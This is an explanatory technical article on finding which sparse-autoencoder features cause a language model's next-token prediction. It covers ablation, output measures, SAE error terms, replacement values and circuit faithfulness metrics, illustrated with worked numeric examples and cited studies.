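# Finding the features that cause a language model's next-token prediction: ablation, attribution and activation ranking

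## Features, activations and causal effects

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network. A recurring problem is finding which parts of a language model's internal state caused it to predict a particular next word. The parts considered here are features, which are directions in the internal state, usually learned by a separate network. They often match something a person can name, such as a plural subject or a bug in a piece of code. Hundreds of features can be active at a single word, but only some of them affect which word comes next. Researchers identify those mainly by removing a feature and running the model again (ablation), or by using gradients to estimate the effect of removing it (attribution). A shortcut that takes less computation is to assume that the most active features are the cause (activation ranking).

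### From tokens to logits

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that sum to one. The difference between two logits therefore equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If a model gives "is" a logit 2 higher than "are" after "The teacher", it assigns "is" about 7.4 times the probability.

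Most large language models are transformers, and in a transformer each token position carries a long vector of numbers from layer to layer. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the work of one layer as plain addition:

state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales this vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to produce the logits. Because layers only add to the stream, researchers can split a final logit into a sum of contributions, one per layer component, if they hold the rescaling factor fixed.

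### Why single neurons are hard to read

Reading a residual stream vector one number at a time is unlikely to work, because there is no reason to expect any particular number to have a meaning of its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a thought experiment. If we multiply the vectors by a random invertible matrix and build the inverse into the weights that read them, the model behaves identically, but every coordinate means something different.

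The coordinates inside an MLP, called neurons, are special because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Some neurons are interpretable, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

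Elhage and colleagues explain this with superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction, with some interference between them. The interference stays tolerable if the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once. In one experiment, a tiny network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, it stored only the two most important. When they were absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. These were small networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how far the results carry over to real ones. Superposition in large language models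 remains a hypothesis, but most work on features relies on it.

### The sparse autoencoder decomposition

If features are directions and only a few are active at a time, a second network can try to learn the directions from examples. That network is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder maps an internal state to a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the state from that list. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the result is

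x = Σ fᵢ vᵢ + b + ε

- x is the model's internal state at one token position and one place in the network, such as the residual stream after a given layer.
- fᵢ is the activation of feature i, a single number that varies with the token and the prompt. Zero means that the feature is off.
- vᵢ is the direction of feature i, a vector of length one that stays the same for every prompt.
- b is a constant vector, the bias.
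- ε is the SAE error term, the part of x that the features and the bias fail to reconstruct.

The equation is exact because ε is whatever remains after subtraction. Replacing the left-hand side with the right-hand side therefore doesn't change the model's prediction, so Marks and colleagues can treat feature activations and error terms as parts of the model itself.

The size of the error term ε varies considerably. Marks and colleagues report that it accounts for 1–15% of the variance of x for their SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. The error term may therefore hold up to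 35% of the variance, and it can affect the model's prediction like any other part of x.

The features do not simply correspond to individual neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of features from their smallest SAE with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of those features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

An SAE's training objective rewards accurate reconstruction of x and few active features, but does not include the token that the model predicts next. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore classes SAEs as correlational tools. An SAE supplies candidate causes of a prediction, and a separate experiment has to show which of them affect the prediction.

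### Activation, sensitivity and contribution

Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on typos in ordinary English. They concluded that it represents errors in code, but noted that they had so far shown only what the feature responds to. To show that it affects the model's output, they had to change its activation. Setting it to three times its maximum activation on a bug-free program led the model to produce an error message. Setting it to a large negative value on a buggy program led the model to predict the output that correct code would have given.

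The activation fᵢ is the strength of the feature on this prompt. Sensitivity is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly. The contribution is how much of the output would be lost if the feature were absent.

An invented example makes the difference concrete. Suppose a model has five features, A to E, and that a single number m measures how strongly it favours its answer (the output measure):

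m = 0.1A + 2B + 3·min(1, (C + D)/3) + 2·min(1, E/2)

The "min" caps a term. For instance, once C + D reaches 3, raising either one further does not increase the term. On the prompt of interest, the activations are A = 10, B = 2, C = 3, D = 3 and E = 4, which gives m = 10.

| Feature | Activation | Term in m | Value of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1A | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2B | 4 |
| C and D | 3 each | 3·min(1, (C + D)/3) | 3 |
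| E | 4 | 2·min(1, E/2) | 2 |

Ranking the five features by activation puts A first and B last, but B contributes the most. A is five times as active as B, but the output is only a twentieth as sensitive to A as to B, so A contributes 1 and B contributes 4.

Removing either C or D alone leaves m at 10, because the other is enough to reach the ceiling. Removing both lowers m to 7, so the pair supplies 3 of the 10 points even though neither feature has an effect when removed alone. C's contribution therefore has no single value unless we specify what happens to D.

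### Interventions, total effects and direct effects

Nobody has such a formula for a real model, so researchers have to measure a feature's contribution by experiment. In the notation of the do-operator, do(fᵢ = r) means that the researcher sets the activation of feature i to r, regardless of what the earlier layers computed, and lets everything that depends on it run as usual. In the decomposition, this adds (r − fᵢ)vᵢ to x and leaves the other features and the error term unchanged.

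The effect of the feature on a prompt p is then the difference between two runs:

effect of feature i = m(p) − m(p | do(fᵢ = r))

In the five-feature model, setting B to zero lowers m from 10 to 6, an effect of 4. Here, as in Mueller and colleagues, the effect is the original value minus the ablated value, so a feature that supports the answer scores positive. Marks and colleagues and McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a supporting feature scores negative.

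Comparing prompts where B happens to be high with prompts where it happens to be low is not enough to show that B affects the answer, which is why we intervene on B. Such prompts differ in other ways too, and an earlier part of the model may be driving both B and the answer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort interpretability claims by this kind of distinction between correlation and causation. A correlation between a feature and refusals shows that refusal can be predicted from the feature. An intervention that produces refusals shows that changing the feature changes the behaviour under the conditions tested. It does not establish that the feature is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt. The measured effect of one intervention on one prompt is about as secure as causal knowledge gets, but claims about other prompts or interventions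 are less secure.

A feature can also influence the output by more than one route, and there are two standard measures of that influence. Ablation measures the total effect, which is the change in the output when every later layer recomputes after the intervention. The direct effect is the change when every other component is held at its value from the original run, so that only the feature's own addition to the final sum changes. To measure it, McGrath and colleagues pass a component's output straight through the unembedding, with the rescaling factor held fixed. The result equals the formally defined direct effect when the component's replacement value is zero.

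These measures can differ greatly. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, ablating an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, because early layers act through later ones. For very late layers, the effect was almost entirely direct. A component at an earlier token position cannot affect the final logits directly, because its information has to pass through attention to reach them.

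Later layers can also offset a change. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) that adds 0.5 directly to the logit of the correct token. Ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, because later components make up the other 0.3. The head's importance is therefore 0.5 if measured by direct effect and 0.2 if measured by total effect. The five-feature model has nothing between its features and m, so the two effects are the same. Removing C has no effect in that model because of the ceiling, not because a later layer compensates.

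### History: from mediation analysis to features

The idea of measuring a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it is much older than language models. Mueller and colleagues trace it to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1973 defined an effect as causally dependent on a cause if it would not have occurred without that cause. Statisticians later asked how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which dates from 2001, gave a definition that also works when effects do not simply add up. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which itself acts on the disease. The indirect effect is what happens if a patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take.

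Under Pearl's general definitions, the total effect equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect in linear systems, but not necessarily in nonlinear ones. For example, a patient might take aspirin only when given a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. If aspirin also does nothing without the drug, the direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the treatment cures the patient. The effects of C and D in the five-feature model also don't add up, but for the opposite reason, since either feature is enough on its own.

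In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this to the language model GPT-2, with neurons and attention heads in the role of the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure how much of that change ran through a given neuron, they kept the sentence about the nurse and set only that neuron to the value it had in the sentence about the man. This is impossible in a drug trial, because no patient can be both treated and untreated, but researchers can run a model on the same sentence as often as they like.

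The effects were concentrated in a few attention heads. On a separate set of sentences about pronouns, changing 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of changing all of them. The direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is nonlinear.

Because of this history, researchers use different names for the same kind of effect, which can be confusing. Vig and colleagues treat the input word as the cause and the neuron as the mediator, so they call the result of changing the neuron alone an *indirect* effect. McGrath and colleagues treat the component itself as the cause, so they call the result of the same kind of experiment its *total* effect. Marks and colleagues follow the older usage, and their "indirect effect" of a feature includes both its direct route to the output and its routes through later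 layers.

The main change after 2020 was in the unit of analysis. McGrath and colleagues still ablated whole layers in 2023 because there was no settled way to group neurons into meaningful units, though they conceded that whole layers were probably too coarse. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offered a way to form such units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces SAEs to decades of earlier work on sparse coding and dates their use on billion-parameter models to mid-2024. That same year, Marks and colleagues took the causal effect that Vig and colleagues had measured for neurons and heads and computed it for feature activations and SAE error terms.

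## Fixing the prediction, the features and the standard of success

A feature's effect is undefined until a researcher chooses the output measure m, the prompts to run, and what counts as a feature. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to settle this first by naming the estimand (the quantity that would answer the question if they could compute it exactly) and the kinds of intervention they will use. If two people ablate the same feature on the same prompt but choose different output measures, one can find a large effect and the other none.

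### The output measure

The usual candidates for m are below, using the example prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the correct answer is "Paris". P is the model's distribution over next tokens in the original run, Q is the distribution after the ablation, and the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary.

| Output measure | Definition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | P(Paris) | The same change in logits looks large near 50% and tiny near 0% or 100% |
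| Log-probability | log P(Paris) | Barely moves once "Paris" is the clear favourite; mixes raising "Paris" with lowering its rivals |
| Logit | logit(Paris) | Credits features that raise many tokens alike |
| Logit difference | logit(Paris) − logit(Rome) | Misses whatever moves both tokens equally; does not show which of the two moved |
| KL divergence | Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)) | Does not show whether the change helped or hurt "Paris" |
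| Accuracy | Is "Paris" ranked first? | Misses every change that crosses no threshold |

A change in probability is a poor measure of a feature's contribution because it depends on how probable the token already was. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the logit of "Paris" and leaves the other logits alone. That same contribution raises the probability of "Paris" from 50% to 88%, from 0.1% to 0.7%, or from 99% to 99.9%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference for this reason in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A component that writes to the residual stream can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, but it can't easily add a fixed number of percentage points to a probability.

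Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much the choice of measure matters. Their experiments restore activations rather than ablate them. They changed a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in" so that the model lost the answer, put back the original activations of one part of the model, and recorded how much of the answer returned. In GPT-2 XL they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at each token position, to test an earlier claim that the model recalls facts at the last token of the subject. The total effect at that token was 4.33 times the total at the subject's middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the prompt with random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the two measures disagreed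 about which tokens mattered more.

Probability can also miss components that work against the answer. The standard example is indirect object identification, in which the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this task through the attention heads of GPT-2 small. Two of the heads push against the correct name. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the changed prompt had already cut the probability of the correct name to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. One of the two heads scored −0.022, short of their cut-off of about −0.027 for a notable effect. The logit difference has no such floor, and it picked up both heads. Ablation has the same problem at the top of the scale. If the model gives its answer a probability of 99%, removing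 a feature that opposes the answer can add at most one percentage point.

The logit difference can also mislead, because general damage to the model's output can look like a meaningful effect. After "The Colosseum is in", the model strongly favours "Rome", so any edit that flattens the output distribution will lower "Rome" and raise the score of "Paris" relative to it. In an ablation on the original prompt, the same damage moves the difference towards zero, which makes it look as if the removed feature supported the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. They also suggest computing several measures on every run, since the run itself takes most of the compute, and trusting the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

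KL divergence measures any change in the model's output distribution, including changes unrelated to the answer under study. This makes it better suited to finding out what a feature does on a given prompt than to finding out what made the model predict "Paris".

### The comparison token

A logit difference needs a second token, and the choice of that token helps define what is measured. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They measured the logit of "Sacramento" minus that of "Albany", the single-token wrong capital to which the model gave the highest probability.

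For example, suppose the logits are 12 for "Sacramento", 9 for "Albany" and 0 for the average token. A feature that promotes city names in general adds 2 to both cities' logits. Without it, the logits are 10 and 7, and the difference is still 3, so the feature scores zero. If the baseline is instead the average of all logits, removing the feature reduces the difference from 12 to 10, so it scores 2. Both scores are correct, but the first measures how much the feature raises Sacramento's logit relative to Albany's, and the second measures the same thing relative to the average token.

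Templeton and colleagues describe their example as somewhat cherry-picked, and report that other baselines could turn up features for trivia questions or geography in general. They suspect that those features steer the model towards naming a city rather than doing something pointless, such as repeating the question. Even with "Albany" as the baseline, the cancellation isn't perfect, because a feature for capitals still had one of the five largest effects. One plausible reason is that the model relies on this feature to get from California to Sacramento, in which case the feature does more than raise every capital's score equally.

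When Templeton and colleagues asked the model a related question, about the biggest rival of Bryant's team (the answer is Boston), the features for California and Los Angeles had little effect. Those features therefore do not strongly affect every prediction the model makes when a prompt mentions Bryant.

The same idea extends to answers longer than one token. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) looked for the features that made a model give harmful advice. They measured the log-loss of a whole completion, which is the negative log-probability of all its tokens together. For each prompt, they sampled one completion with the bad behaviour and one without it, then took the difference between each feature's scores on the two. The harmless completion serves the same purpose as "Albany". Some features make both completions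 more likely, such as those for fluent English or the topic of the prompt, and their scores should mostly cancel.

### Prompts, positions and the source of the text

The simplest design removes each feature on a single prompt. This explains one prediction, but the measured effect combines everything the feature was doing on that prompt. A researcher can isolate part of that effect with a contrast pair, as in the GPT-2 experiment with "nurse" and "man", by replacing the feature's activation with its value on a second prompt that differs in one respect. Only features that respond to that difference can then have an effect.

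A contrast pair isolates the components that behave differently on its two prompts. This is its strength, but it's easy to forget when reading the results. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This pair can reveal the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that recognise a political leader or signal that the answer should be a country. Those components do the same thing on both prompts, even though the model may be unable to answer without them.

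Small changes to the pair of prompts can greatly affect which heads a method finds. In the sentence about Mary and John, three heads copy the correct name to the output. Zhang and Nanda missed most of these heads when they swapped the second "John" for "Mary". When they replaced the first two names with random ones, almost every variant of the method found all three. They explain that the first change traces which name the model should pick, and the second traces where the model handles the names themselves. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, fixes the contrast prompt for every test item because the choice of contrast largely defines the task. If the contrast replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right person over a random name, which differs slightly from naming the right person.

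Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts while exploring and a wide range of prompts when confirming a finding. But many behaviours have no obvious contrast prompt. For example, nobody knows in advance which word to change so that a model stops giving bad advice. This makes it attractive to pair completions instead, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did.

Averaging a feature's effects over many prompts removes quirks of wording, but it requires deciding how to treat token positions. The same feature can have different effects at the subject and at the verb, so Arora, Wu and colleagues treat these as separate candidates in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). This works when every prompt follows one template, since the fourth token, for example, always has the same role. In free text the fourth token has no fixed role, so Marks and colleagues sum a feature's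 effects over all positions in each prompt before averaging over prompts, which loses the information about where the feature acted. Looking only at the final token would miss features that act earlier. In "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model has to detect that "athlete" is singular several words before it predicts the verb.

A researcher also has to choose whether to measure effects on a completion that the model sampled or on one that somebody else supplied. Dupre la Tour and Mossing argue for sampled completions. If the model would never have written a sentence, then no features caused it to do so, and high scores may just mark features that *could* push the model towards it. Finding such features is still useful for steering a model, but it doesn't show what caused the model's own output.

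### Units and layers

Features can come from an SAE trained on the residual stream, which decomposes everything the layers so far have written, or from one trained on the output of an MLP or attention layer, which decomposes only what that layer adds. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input through a sparse list of features. A cross-layer transcoder also uses those features to predict the outputs of several later layers.

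Neurons can serve as features without extra training, but papers use the word for two different things. Marks and colleagues mean any single coordinate of an internal state, including the output of an MLP, while Arora and colleagues mean only the coordinates inside the MLP, just after the nonlinearity. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, this choice alone made the sets of neurons Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times smaller. A claim that neurons do well or badly is therefore hard to judge without knowing which kind the researchers used.

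A search can find only what is present at the layer it examines, so failing to find a step at one layer is weak evidence that the model skipped it. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream because it is smaller than the inside of an MLP, so training takes less compute, and the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. But for some prompts, the features with the largest effects mainly described the input words or the coming output, with nothing interesting in between. They suspect that the important steps happened before or after the middle layer. If the model completes a step in the first third of its layers, only the result may remain by the middle layer, and a step in the last third has not happened yet.

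Covering every layer avoids this but requires an SAE for each. Marks and colleagues had SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, in a model with only 70 million parameters. They considered training SAEs the main obstacle to using the method on larger models.

### The SAE error term

There are three ways to treat the SAE error term ε.

- Keep it. The error stays at its original value in every run, as it does when ablating one feature. This is risky when testing a whole set, because the errors may supply much of the answer and make a poor set of features look good.
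- Ablate it. The features then have to do all the work, which is the strictest test. But the model may fail because the SAE is inaccurate, even if the chosen features are the right ones.
- Count it as a node. Each error term gets its own score, and enters the set if the score is high enough. Marks and colleagues do this, and Arora and colleagues follow them for SAEs.

Counting errors as nodes seems the most honest option, since it shows how much of the explanation depends on something nobody can interpret. But it makes the size of a set misleading, because one error node is an entire vector and can carry far more information than one feature. Marks and colleagues accept that comparing such sets with sets of neurons is unfair, so they also tested their sets without the errors. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how well any set could do, while removing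 only the MLP and attention errors did less harm. But the errors could not produce the right verb by themselves, since ablating a few features destroyed performance on the task even with every error term left in place.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Suppose the scoring is done and a researcher proposes a set of features, S, as the cause of a prediction. Let M be the set of all nodes and ∅ the empty set. Then m(S) is the average output measure when the researcher ablates every node outside S and lets the nodes inside S compute as usual. It follows that m(M) describes the intact model and m(∅) the model with everything ablated. Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues use two ratios:

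faithfulness = (m(S) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M \ S) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M \ S is the complement of S, meaning every node not in S. A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is misleading, because a low score is good.

Subtracting m(∅) removes what the model would predict without information about this prompt. If the model favours singular verbs regardless of the prompt, the set should get no credit for that. If the SAE errors stay in place in every run, m(∅) also includes their contribution, and the ratios describe only the part of the prediction that the features contribute.

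The five-feature model from earlier shows why both ratios are needed. Its output is m = 10, and setting all five features to zero gives m(∅) = 0.

| Set S | m(S) | Faithfulness | m(M \ S) | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, E | 6 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.4 |
| B, C, E | 9 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.4 |
| B, C, D, E | 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

Adding C raises faithfulness from 0.6 to 0.9 but leaves completeness unchanged, because D can replace C when C is removed. Adding D does not change faithfulness but lowers completeness to 0.1. A researcher who looked only at faithfulness would stop at B, C and E and miss D.

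### Sufficient sets and necessary sets

A set of features is sufficient if it can produce the prediction without the other features, and necessary if the prediction fails without it. In the table, B, C and E are sufficient for 90% of the output, but ablating all three still leaves 40% of it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the general pattern with logic gates. Each input of an OR gate is sufficient but not necessary, while each input of an AND gate is necessary but not sufficient. Removing features one at a time therefore finds both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate.

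Whether a set of components counts as sufficient also depends on the experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that reads both words then raises the logit of "Prize". If the researcher starts from a prompt of random words and sets that neuron to its value on the real prompt, the model predicts "Prize", so the neuron is sufficient. Yet ablating the head on the real prompt breaks the prediction, so the neuron is not the whole mechanism. Faithfulness as defined above is harder to satisfy than this restoring test, and the neuron alone would fail it because it would have to compute its activation with the head ablated. "Sufficient" can mean that forcing the set to its original values restores the answer, or that the set can compute the answer from the prompt.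 Only the second meaning requires the set to include the earlier steps.

Wang and colleagues, who introduced the three standards for their set of 26 attention heads, defined completeness more strictly. With F as the average logit difference, they required that for *every* subset K of S,

|F(S \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small.

The set and the full model should behave alike when the same parts are removed from both. When K = S, the mismatch is |F(∅) − F(M \ S)|, which is the numerator of the completeness ratio up to sign. The ratio therefore checks only one of exponentially many subsets, and the choice of subset can matter. Their set reached 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, and it looked complete when they chose K at random or removed whole classes of heads. But a search that added heads to K one at a time to maximize the mismatch found values of up to 3.09, nearly as large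 as the full model's logit difference.

Minimality guards against padding. The obvious test is to drop each feature and see whether faithfulness falls, but in the set B, C, D and E this would condemn both C and D, and removing both costs 3 points. Wang and colleagues instead asked whether, for each node v, there is *some* group K whose removal exposes its contribution:

|F(S \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(S \ K)| should be large.

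With K = {C}, dropping D lowers the output from 9 to 6, so D belongs in the set. All 26 of their heads passed this test, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference. A set whose members all pass may still not be the smallest possible, and researchers rarely claim to have found the smallest.

Faithfulness scores can fall above 1 or below 0. A set can score above 1 if it leaves out features that oppose the answer, and it scores below 0 if it does worse than an empty set. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a set found in GPT-2 using indirect-object sentences with two people scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. Definitions of faithfulness also vary. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) uses the distance between the set's behaviour and the model's, so lower is better. *Transformer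 Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small changes in method often shift the scores considerably.

Mueller and colleagues trace part of the confusion to researchers using one word for two aims, and their benchmark separates them. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the set that a method picks when it may keep a fraction k of the model:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1

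CPR (circuit performance ratio) rewards sets that produce the answer strongly, so higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) penalises any departure from the full model, including doing *better* than it, so zero is best. Both average over many sizes, which rewards methods that do well with small sets and removes the need to justify a single cut-off. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report of a competition that used the benchmark, suggests CPR for finding what helps a model succeed and CMD for explaining everything it does on a task. CMD is better for explaining why a model gave one particular answer, because the features that made the answer less likely are part of the explanation.

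## Ablating one feature and measuring the change

The main difficulties in ablating a feature are choosing what value to set its activation to and deciding what to compare the result with.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on the prompt. Record the output measure m and the internal state x at the chosen layer and token position.
2. Pass x through the SAE's encoder to get the activations, and decode them to get the reconstruction. Subtract the reconstruction from x to get the error term ε.
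3. Change the activation of feature i from fᵢ to the replacement value r. Leave every other activation alone.
4. Decode the edited activations and add ε back.
5. Run the model again with this edited state in place of x, and let all later layers recompute.
6. Subtract the new value of m from the original one.

Suppose the internal state has two numbers, x = (4, 3), and two features are active. The first has direction (1, 0) and activation 3, and the second has direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 2. With a bias of zero, they reconstruct (4.2, 1.6), so the error term is (−0.2, 1.4). Setting the second feature's activation to zero leaves (3, 0) from the first feature, and adding the error term gives (2.8, 1.4). This equals x minus 2 × (0.6, 0.8), the second feature's contribution. In practice, researchers often skip the decoding and subtract this contribution from x directly, which gives the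 same result.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes zeroing a feature differently, as subtracting the state's whole projection onto the feature's direction. In the example, that projection is 4.8, not 2. The extra 2.8 comes from the first feature and the error term, which both point partly along the same direction. Subtracting the projection removes everything in the state along that direction, including what the SAE assigned to other features. Papers may call either edit "zero ablation", so it's worth checking which one a paper uses.

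### Why the error term has to go back in

If a researcher leaves out ε in step 4, the edited state differs from x in two ways: the feature is missing, and so is everything that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Write x̂ for the reconstruction and x̂₋ᵢ for the reconstruction without feature i. The measured difference is then

m(x) − m(x̂₋ᵢ) = [m(x) − m(x̂)] + [m(x̂) − m(x̂₋ᵢ)]

The first bracket is the damage from using the SAE at all, which is the same for every feature. Suppose the reconstruction alone lowers the logit difference by 0.5, and two features have effects of 0.03 and 0.06. Their measured effects would be 0.53 and 0.56, so they would look almost equally important. A feature with no effect would still measure 0.5.

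The reconstruction damage can be large. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) measured how much worse a model predicted text when an attention layer's output was replaced with its SAE reconstruction. A score of 100% means no damage, and 0% means as much damage as replacing the output with zeros. The SAEs scored between 76% and 99% on the twelve layers of GPT-2 small, and 75% on one layer of Gemma-2B, where the reconstruction did a quarter as much damage as zeroing the output.

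Another option is to leave the error term out of both runs, so that the first bracket cancels. This isolates the feature but measures its effect in a damaged model. Because the later layers are nonlinear, the feature may matter more or less in the damaged model than in the original. The damaged model may not even make the prediction the researcher wanted to explain.

### One position or all of them

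A feature can be active at several tokens in a prompt. Ablating it at one token measures its effect on the prediction from that position, while ablating it at every token measures its total effect. The single-position effects don't necessarily add up to the total. For example, if the model can use the same information from either of two tokens, removing it from one may change nothing, even if removing it from both changes the prediction.

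The effect also depends on which prediction we look at. Rofin and colleagues were interested in features that help with later tokens more than with the next one. They took SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, ablated each at a token where it was active, and measured the KL divergence between the intact and ablated predictions. For each feature they computed the ratio

Q = (sum of the divergences at all later predictions) / (divergence at the next prediction)

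Most features with very high or very low Q had to do with programming or the formal structure of the text. A feature with a high Q can look unimportant if you ablate it at one token and check only the next prediction.

### The five-feature example

As a reminder, the five-feature model has A = 10, B = 2, C = D = 3, E = 4 and

m = 0.1A + 2B + 3·min(1, (C + D)/3) + 2·min(1, E/2) = 10

Setting each feature to zero in turn gives effects of 1 for A, 4 for B, 0 for C, 0 for D and 2 for E. These sum to 7, although m is 10. C and D contribute the missing 3 points, but ablating either one alone has no effect because the other replaces it.

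Single-feature effects sum to m(p) minus its value when all features are set to zero if the features contribute separately. This isn't guaranteed in a real model, so the effects can't be treated as shares of the output. The procedure also needs a new run for every feature, which takes a lot of compute when hundreds are active.

### What to replace the activation with

Zero is only one possible replacement value, and each alternative measures something different.

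| Replacement value | What the effect measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What the feature adds by being on at all | Unnatural for a feature that is almost always on |
| Dataset mean | What the feature adds by differing from its average | The average may be a value the feature never takes |
| Position-specific mean | What it adds by differing from its usual level at that point in a template | Needs prompts that line up token by token |
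| Value on a paired prompt | What it adds to the difference between two prompts | Misses whatever the two prompts share |
| Resampled values | The average loss when the activation comes from a random other prompt | Needs many runs, and can insert misleading information |
| Optimal constant | The loss that remains under the best single fixed value | Needs a search for every feature |

The answers can be far apart in the five-feature model. Suppose that on other prompts A averages 9, B averages 0.5, and E averages 2 because it is 0 on half of them and 4 on the other half. Suppose also that a paired prompt has the same activations as the original, except that B is 0.

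| Feature | Zero | Mean | Resampled, on average | Paired prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| C or D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Feature A is strongly active on every prompt, so it scores 1 when set to zero but only 0.1 when set to its average. The mean and resampled columns agree for A and B, whose contributions are linear, but not for E. E's average of 2 is just enough to reach the ceiling of its term, so mean ablation shows no effect. But E is never 2 on any prompt, and resampling sets it to 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which lowers the output by 1 point on average. With the paired prompt, only B gets a nonzero score, because no other feature differs between the two prompts.

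Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero usually has no special meaning for a model component. SAE features are an exception, since zero means that the feature is off, as it is on most tokens. The choice hardly matters for a rare feature, because its mean is close to zero. A feature that fires on one token in a thousand with an activation of 5 has a mean of 0.005. The choice matters more for features that are active on much of the text. It also matters more when the researcher averages over prompts for one task, because a normally rare feature may be active on every prompt.

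The result of mean ablation can depend on whether the mean is taken over all positions or separately at each position. For example, in a set of 15-token prompts built from one template, a feature that marks the second mention of a name might have an activation of 4 at the repeated name and zero everywhere else. Its mean over all positions is about 0.27, so replacing the activation with that mean nearly removes the feature. Its mean at the repeated name is 4, so using the position-specific mean changes nothing and the feature scores zero. Both results are correct, because the model may need to detect the repetition even though the feature doesn't distinguish these prompts from one another.

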